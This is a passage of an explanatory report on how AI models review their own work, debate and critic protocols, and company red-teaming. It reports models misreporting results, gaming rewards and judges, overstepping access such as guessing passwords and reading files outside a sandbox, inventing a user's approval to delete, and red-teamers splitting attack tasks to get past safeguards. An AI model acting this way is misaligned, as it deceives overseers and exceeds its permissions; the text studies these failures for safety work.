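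The clearest results come from code correctness, where there is an independent standard. The models wrote patches for real software problems, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the models' ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

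In a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that the rater ranked the incorrect patch above the correct one in about one pair in 100. When the patches appeared as the rater's own work, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about eight and eleven misranked pairs in 100. The rater was most lenient towards incorrect patches, whose ratings rose, while ratings of correct patches changed less.

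A second test used code with security holes. The researchers planted fake maintainers' notes in the source files, with instructions to do something unsafe, such as use an outdated dependency or an insecure command. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so approving any of them was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work.

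These experiments come closer to measuring whether a model excuses its mistakes than whether it overlooks them, because the request already identifies the item to be rated. They don't fully separate the two, since a long patch has many lines and a mild rating could mean that the model missed the security hole or that it noticed the hole and played it down. The email tests contained less to miss. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but rated the same disclosure at 0 when it appeared as its own action. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

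Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and varied only the label (your own work, another model's work, or no label). A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the patch was placed where the model's own output would be. The models were probably not protecting themselves deliberately, since a model with that aim could have acted on the label. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend choices they have already committed to.

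The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but the two experiments tested different skills. Training on long reasoning apparently teaches a model to recheck its work while it solves a mathematical problem, but may do little to make it judge finished code strictly.

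Developers could easily miss the problem because they typically test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same two formats, presented as its own earlier work, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who saw that score might set an approval threshold based on it and then use the monitor on code the monitor itself wrote, where it would let through more faulty patches than expected. Khullar and colleagues found the largest bias when models judged items they had actually generated, so tests need to include such items.

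The bias showed up in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. The tasks were short, and the authors don't know how strong the bias would be over a long agentic session.

A related problem is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to prefer its own answers when comparing them with other people's. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less prone to it and were sometimes more so. Preferring one's own answer can be reasonable if it is better, but that doesn't justify the preference found in the November results of Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its staff's everyday tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard for Epoch's employees, and that the models preferred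 their own output to better human work.

### Leaving faults out of the report

A model may also know about a weakness in its work and leave it out when describing the work to others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a method for training models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

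Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Both models recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

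The write-ups left out the number of runs, so readers couldn't discount the best score as the evaluator does in Di Tillio and colleagues' models of selection. They also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the AI models had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and leave open how far the AI models were cheating deliberately and how far they were confused or incoherent.

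Another Epoch case looks more like an honest misjudgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It noticed the failures but presented them as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Asking Astra to look at the failed runs would not have helped, because it had already done so and drawn the wrong conclusion.

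### Taking the choice away from the model

The simplest change is to move the review to a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this for general use, on the hypothesis that a model will treat its work as outside material if it sees that work in a separate session. The AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' baseline format suggests that this removes much of the leniency. A new conversation takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the system can't reuse what it has already computed. The model in the new session also still decides which of the forty claims to check. Developers can go further and have a separate critic model look for faults and reward it for finding them.

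In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a model to avoid harmful answers with little human labelling of harm. It was an early way to take some of the choice of what to criticise away from the model. The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 that the researchers had written, and then revised the answer. It repeated this with newly drawn principles, and the researchers trained a model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model used a randomly drawn principle to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices were used to compute the reward for further training. Human raters judged the resulting models less harmful than about equally helpful models trained on human feedback.

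The draw prevented the model from always criticising its answers on the point where they were strongest. But with four rounds and 16 principles, the chance that a given principle came up at least once for any single answer was 1 − (15/16)^4, or about 23%. The principles did overlap, and training used a great many answers. The model could also choose which sentences to check against the principle. The researchers had written the list, so no principle about a kind of harm they had left out could be drawn. The critique step may have mattered less than it seems, because Bai and colleagues found that, for large models, asking directly for a less harmful rewrite worked about as well as asking for a critique first.

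OpenAI's work on *confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the draw with a complete list. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report stating whether it complied with each instruction it was supposed to follow. The confession is rewarded for honesty, separately from the answer, so admitting that it cut a corner doesn't reduce the model's reward for the task. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the trained models had a low rate of false negatives, meaning misbehaviour that the confession fails to report.

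Going through every instruction makes it harder for the model to omit an awkward one, and a reader can check the report against the original instructions for omissions. But the list can still leave out faults that break no instruction. The model also confesses in the same conversation as its answer, the kind of format in which Khullar and colleagues found leniency. They name confessions as an example of a technique that attributes the work to the model reviewing it. Training for honesty may offset the bias, but their experiments didn't test that.

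Dietz and colleagues' own method shows most clearly that assigning the target is sometimes not enough. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk favoured answers that mention a country's population in brackets, even where it is irrelevant. An outsider who reads such an answer sees an odd detail but cannot know why it is there.

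One technique adds a small set of extra weights, called an honest persona, to the model. The weights are off while the model answers and on while it reviews its answer. An inserted instruction sets the subject of the review, such as whether the model flattered the user or made up statistics. In half of the test answers, the model exploited a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
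|---|---|---|
| The altered model, extra weights off | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The altered model, extra weights on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

With the weights off, the altered model received the same kind of review instruction and never reported a problem, even though someone else had chosen the target and the model had the relevant knowledge. With the weights on, it did much better than the ordinary Llama, which could judge only from the text. So a model can be the best-informed reviewer of its own work, provided something makes it report what it knows. The honest persona did almost as well, at 96.3%, when its training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards.

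The exact figures should be treated with caution because the researchers trained each version once, tried two to four review instructions on it, and reported the best result. The test also had an even split between exploiting and clean answers, which makes the method look better than it would when faulty work is rare. In the archive of 1,000 transcripts with 20 faulty ones, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 19 of the faulty transcripts and 46 of the sound ones. People could manage to read those 65 transcripts, but most of the flags would be false alarms.

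### When something outside the model can check the answer

Self-critique without outside information can make good work worse. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, tested five non-reasoning models that reviewed and revised their own answers without outside help. The models found some faults that weren't there, and their revisions improved 233 answers but spoiled 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, probably because the models had more correct answers to spoil on the easy ones.

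If a perfect outside check had compared each revised answer with the original and kept the revision only when it was better, the 342 harmful revisions would have had no effect. The net loss of 109 answers would have become a gain of 233, without the models getting any better at criticising themselves.

*Cross-Context Review* cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no earlier work showing that models could correct themselves using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that models often fail to repair their reasoning without informative signals from outside.

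Programming often supplies such signals. If a model writes a patch and one of the project's tests fails, the model has to deal with that failure whether or not it would have chosen to look there. It can still misread the cause, but rating its own work highly won't change the test result. Self-critique can then suggest possible repairs, and the model can use the tests to choose which to keep. An agent that tries ten repairs and keeps the one that passes benefits from its own criticism even if the other nine criticisms were wrong.

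Tests protect only against the faults they check for. A patch can pass every test of whether a feature works and still contain a security hole that nobody wrote a test for. If the agent writes the tests, or is allowed to edit them, it is again choosing what to examine.

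## What changes when an opponent chooses the target?

Many answers can't be checked with a test, and a judge may have time to examine only a small part of one. One remedy is to let an opponent choose that part and to reward the opponent for exposing faults. If the opponent can tell where the answer is weakest, it will send the judge there. The judge then needs to check only that point, because if it holds up, the rest probably does too.

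### One false step in ten

Suppose a model called Alice adds up ten invoices, for $12, $30, $25, $8, $40, $15, $22, $18, $35 and $45, and reports a total of $260 instead of $250. At the seventh step Alice added 22 to 130 and got 162, and every later step carries the error forward. A judge has time to check one addition. If the judge picks it at random, the chance of finding the mistake is one in ten.

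Now add a second model, Bob, which earns a reward if the judge rejects Alice's answer. The two narrow down their disagreement:

1. Alice gives the running total after five invoices as 115. Bob accepts this but disputes the final 260, so the error lies in steps six to ten.
2. Alice gives the total after eight invoices as 180. Bob disputes it, which leaves steps six to eight.
3. Alice gives the total after seven as 162. Bob disputes that too, which leaves steps six and seven.
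4. Alice gives the total after six as 130. Bob accepts it, so only the seventh step is still in dispute.
5. The judge adds 22 to 130, gets 152 and rejects Alice's answer.

Each exchange roughly halves the disputed part of the calculation, so a calculation with 1,000 steps needs about ten exchanges and one with a million steps needs about twenty. Lying about a midpoint doesn't help Alice, because it puts an error in the first half, which Bob can then dispute. If Bob had disputed a correct total, Alice would have won the final check.

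In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of game for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The method also applies to questions that don't involve arithmetic, such as where someone should go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge can decide the passport question without hearing about beaches or the weather.

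Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, with 1 meaning acceptance. If Alice argues alone, she succeeds if there is some argument x for which H(q, x) = 1. If Bob opposes her, she needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y, though the judge reads only the reply Bob picks. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play and enough turns, a judge who can do only quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With one speaker, the limit is NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

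"AI safety via debate" rests its proposal on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical question. Its experiment was small. A simple classifier, acting as judge, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two agents defending different answers took turns revealing them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one, a safeguard that is missing when a debate is about facts that nobody can show to the judge.

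Anthropic (2023) described a later debate design in which the judge weighs the whole exchange instead of a single point. This makes the process less brittle, but some questions take enormous effort to resolve.

### When the opponent can't find the error

Bob can recompute any running total, so he always knows which half of the sum is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often keep an opponent from knowing where the error was. In what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both debaters know that an argument contains an error, but neither can locate it.

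Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can run a standard test proving that the number is not prime, so one of the two statements must be false. But he can't reliably say which one without factoring the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to cause trouble, but they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, by resting the false answer on many plausible subclaims, each about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.

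If Bob knows that one of ten steps is false but not which one, Bob can only guess, and the judge's single check catches the error one time in ten. If each step divides into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten more, the chance falls to one in 1,000. The judge can't take Bob's word that an error exists, since Bob could say the same of a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checking would have found a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

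Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a game in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides the answer into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

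In the ten-step case, Bob can give each step a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a step, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Alice gains 0.1 if the step is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Choosing the target gives Alice, the party under review, no advantage here, because the reward depends on proving Bob's estimate wrong.

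Defending a correct argument is harder for an honest Alice than in ordinary debate, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. If ten independent steps must all be true and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 35% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If every subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. When two-thirds of a set of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of the studies find this has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. For a chain of ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Random selection among ten steps needs about 10^d debates, so the strict chain has no advantage over it.

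The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are true, which is a safer mistake than accepting false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. In a discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscation.

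Nobody has yet made the method work in training. Guan and Hou tried it in *When Debate Fails* (2026), using Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The small model's accuracy as the estimator stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the researchers didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the failure is little evidence about whether the protocol would withstand them.

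### What experiments with debate have found

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed and alone decides what to show the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from an opponent quoting passages that the judge would not otherwise have seen.

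Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also used hidden texts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but they trained the debaters to win. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in earlier work had judged a lone consultant correct about 90% of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge. With the new judge, debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

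In the same year, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published work on models that critique code written by other models. Elasky and colleagues cite it as evidence that such critiques help people find flaws and that the critic models sometimes hallucinate problems.

Elasky and colleagues' own experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with everything visible to the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. The critic had no effect in the other two pairings,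 where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. With only five pairings, the researchers couldn't fully separate these conditions from general ability. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

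*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the version without an opponent, Alice, the model giving the answers, earned reward whenever the judge accepted one. Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated it, and was doing this in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

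With Bob present, the judge voted eight times on each answer. Alice's reward was the share of votes for acceptance, and Bob's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain is modest, but accuracy lasted through much more training than without Bob, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

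The evidence conflicts on whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, and favouring the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. The Arcadia experiment covered 28 questions and selected from existing answers, so Alice may have had too little practice to learn the fixed critic's weaknesses, which a model could learn over long training.

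Human judges seem to benefit too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The full set of experiments involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but didn't improve after consultancy. The starting point was low because, by design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

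### The cost in false alarms

A critic rewarded for finding faults also has reason to exaggerate or invent them. Early in Kenton and colleagues' training, Bob, the critic, often conceded that an answer was correct, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob routinely made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. In early runs with no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers restored the balance by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, but this left less room to explain a subtle error.

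Suppose a critic gains one point when the judge accepts an objection and loses L points when the judge rejects it. Objecting raises the critic's expected score whenever the chance of acceptance is above L/(1 + L). With no penalty, even a weak objection raises it. With L = 3, the chance must be above 75%, so the critic will stay silent about a real fault if it has only a 60% chance of convincing the judge. The penalty also depends on the judge's decision, so it doesn't deter the critic from inventing a fault that the judge will accept.

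Two recent benchmarks report both catch rates and false-alarm rates. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers false statements in scientific peer reviews, and *RPCBench* (2026) covers recommendation requests that rest on a faulty premise. The table applies their rates to the archive of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which are faulty. Because the tasks differ, the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't rank the reviewers.

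| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound items flagged | Faulty transcripts flagged, of 20 | Sound transcripts flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained as a detector (HalluPeer) | 100% | 22.1% | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (HalluPeer) | 85% | 0.3% | 17 | 3 |
| Eleven models together (RPCBench) | 49.5% | 0.55% | 10 | 5 |

The first reviewer finds three more faults than the second but raises 214 more false alarms, or about 71 for each extra fault. Only a serious fault would justify that much extra reading. The HalluPeer catch rates come from only 20 real cases.

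Better reviewers can catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched apps for defects that researchers had planted. Claude Opus filed fewer reports in Anthropic's Claude Code tool than in a simpler set-up (237 against 383), but it found more of the defects and a larger share of its reports were right. HalluPeer's training raised its detector's catch rate from 95% to 100% and lowered its false alarms from 29.5% to 22.1%.

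A second critic can screen the first one's reports, but it also makes mistakes. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) describes an agent that searches code for security holes and a critic that challenges doubtful findings. The challenges led the agent to drop 568 false alarms, but also 97 real vulnerabilities. Invented flaws can also make a judge doubt real ones. The Arcadia researchers noticed that their critic, which had to write without reasoning first, often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had grown suspicious.

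### Does a copy of the same model count as an opponent?

Telling a model to be critical doesn't reward it for finding faults. Kenton and colleagues told Bob either to confirm correct answers and raise only material flaws, or to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both instructions because the reward was the same. A copy of Alice can therefore have an opponent's incentives if its reward rises when Alice's falls. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no such reward and was free to agree. It was closer to a second reviewer, and it didn't lead judges to make up objections to correct answers.

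A copy of Alice also has the best chance of knowing what she knows. Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go, where a novice can't judge a strong program's move but can ask another copy of the program for the best reply. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows, and would fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model. An independent but weaker opponent might be like Bob with the RSA number, sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. Knowing the correct answer isn't always enough either, since when Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions but made slow progress at convincing the judge.

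A copy of the model may share the original's blind spots. Starting it in a new conversation makes it less lenient but doesn't give it knowledge the original lacks.

*ACT as Human* (2025) gives some idea of how much a different model improves on self-review. The researchers used models to pick out images that were probably mislabeled, so that people could recheck them. On one collection of about 50,000 images, random selection wasted 4,866 checks on correct labels. GPT-4o reviewing its own labels wasted 2,805, and the best of the other models wasted 2,692, so self-review achieved nearly all of the improvement. On a smaller collection of car photographs, the figures were 704, 594 and 514, so using a different model helped more. The comparison somewhat favors the other models, because the researchers picked the best one for each collection.

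So a copy is a reasonable opponent for finding faults that the model could recognise but has no reason to mention, though a poor one for finding faults it can't recognise. Whoever runs the debate also limits what the copy can challenge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, and the researchers chose the questions, the judge and the word limit. Bob could attack any line of an answer but couldn't ask for a different question. If a company sets up such a debate to examine its own model, the opponent chooses targets only within the limits the company sets.

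## Who sets the targets in a company's own red-teaming?

A company that red-teams its own model gives the attackers a brief. The company decides which model version and kinds of harm to test, whether the safeguards are on, how long the attackers have, where they start and what counts as success. It also decides what to publish afterwards.

Companies describe some of these choices in *system cards*, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

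### One exercise, from brief to report

Anthropic's internal test of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards uses an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that stands in for a human red-teamer. The harms tested include ransomware, large-scale data theft, attacks on known software flaws, remote control of hacked machines and self-replication. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting the attacker's server. The attacker can call Fable up to 400 times, sees when the safeguards block a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. For this round, Anthropic dropped two tasks that no longer worked and added seven. Anthropic doesn't explain in its description of the test why it chose these harms or the limit of 400 calls. The score doesn't measure whether Fable would help with kinds of attack outside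 the task list.

The choice of configuration can matter more than the choice of model. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), compared with 54% for the older Mythos 5. With the consumer app's system prompt, Fable's rate was 94%. Anthropic published both of Fable's figures, but a company could publish only the higher one without saying anything false.

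The choice of attacker can even change which model looks safer. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tests Claude models against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Its automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. This year Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and an optional layer of protection was off.

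| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 in the first column and much less safe in the second. Fable's figures also partly reflect another model, because the older Opus 4.8 answers when Fable's cybersecurity filter blocks a request. All the successful attacks in Fable's second-column results came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. Anthropic chose to include Opus 4.8's answers in the test of Fable because users receive them too.

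How bad the result looks then depends on the scoring rule. The earlier attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The first figure is useful to a customer who wants to know the risk from a single malicious file, and the second to one who faces a persistent attacker.

The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as permitted work, because Fable had found and patched the flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each allowed, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and four produced one with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic's headline result was that nobody obtained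 a complete working attack from Fable alone. A stricter rule, counting any working attack Fable contributed to, would have given a total of four. That rule is reasonable, because real attackers can use two models. Anthropic replies that it expects weaker models could have managed comparable results unaided, but it reports no test of this.

Before publication, Anthropic asked an older model, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and candid, and wrote that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". Staff had grouped three incidents together, but the card describes only one in detail and covers the other two in aggregate. The draft also left out some known gaps in testing, such as the small number of scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published these reservations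 and replied that it needed other companies' permission to describe the two incidents, and that it considered them less worrying than the one it described in detail. Although the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, it identified omissions that an outsider with only the finished card could not have known about.

### Theatre, or inside knowledge?

Feffer and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They compared exercises from across the industry and found little agreement about their purpose, their targets, the testing conditions, or what companies did with the results. A company could therefore say it had red-teamed a model without revealing much about the model. The September card gives far more detail than that about conditions and results, but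 much less about how Anthropic chose the targets, so that part of the criticism still applies.

The usual reply is that insiders know best where to attack, and the same card contains a good example. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, Anthropic's staff noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. The model earned reward for guessing common passwords, or for more drastic ways of getting past the login. Staff then built a separate test with a login screen, and every Claude model they tried guessed passwords in every run. When they audited all the practice environments for computer use, they found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have had little reason to look there.

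But insiders had missed the problem before. They had checked the environments using older, weaker models that couldn't find some of the tricks, and hadn't rechecked old environments after improving their methods. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models reached things they shouldn't have. In one incident, an outside partner let Fable 5.1 send code to a compiler outside its *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The model used the compiler to read files it had no permission to see in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Inside knowledge is a good reason to let staff choose some targets, but not all of them.

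### How written scenarios limit an automated search

In much red-teaming, one model now probes another. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this. According to Anthropic, an automated agent holds long conversations with the model under test, playing the users and faking any tool results, and Petri then scores the model's behaviour. Each session starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. A seed might ask the agent to play a manager who wants help hiding a safety defect. The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models.

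Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the total to 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each seed with two different auditing models and had three models judge every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores for each model tested. The extra judges make the scoring less noisy, but the scores still cover only 181 starting situations.

People write the seeds by brainstorming, reading safety research and looking at real incidents. They discard ideas that seem redundant or unlikely to reveal much, try the rest on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. Anthropic suggests sometimes including older models in these trials because they misbehave more readily, which helps show whether a seed works. Testing this way is sensible, but it favours seeds that tempt existing models. A seed that would tempt only a future model could seem not to work and be discarded, although Anthropic tells writers to consider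 behaviours that only more capable models might show.

With Bloom, a later Anthropic tool, a model does more of the writing. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattery, and Bloom generates situations that might bring it out and measures how often it appears. Anthropic built it because evaluations take a long time to develop and can become obsolete, for instance when they leak into the training data of new models. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, though not each situation, so Bloom doesn't measure behaviours that nobody thinks to name.

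The audit in the September card is much larger. It starts from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and runs about 4,100 sessions per model. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, describes an earlier version with about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions. The investigating model can rewind conversations and, in some sessions, give the target model real software to operate on an isolated computer. A judge scores each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, whatever the scenario was about.

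The average scores depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose model A goes wrong in 10% of fraud scenarios and no hacking scenarios, while model B does the reverse. With 400 fraud scenarios and 100 hacking scenarios, A fails 40 times and B 10 times. If the numbers of scenarios are swapped, B fails four times as often as A. Anthropic calls the mix in Petri "largely arbitrary" and advises using the scores mainly to compare models, but as this example shows, even a comparison can depend on the mix. The card's section on the larger audit gives the broad types of scenario, but not the number of each or how the writers decided what to include.

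It does list seven blind spots. The audit has few very long sessions, few realistic groups of agents working together and few conversations in languages other than English. It also needs more tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox. Listing a gap can lead a company to fill it. The system card for the next version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on impossible tasks.

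Scenarios can also fail to reveal a behaviour they were written to provoke. With about two sessions per scenario, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time in one situation has only a 2% chance of being caught there. Anthropic responded to Mythos 5's complaint about rare behaviours that no feasible number of sessions could characterise them well.

Companies base many test scenarios on failures that have already happened. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI knew to look for the problem only because of the incident.

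### Reading real use instead

A reviewer who reads what a model did for real users doesn't have to imagine the situation first. Anthropic's automated monitors of internal use found behavior that few scenario writers would have thought of. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. In another, Fable was counting alerts that no human had responded to. It reported congratulations from a user whose name it had made up, and reset the count.

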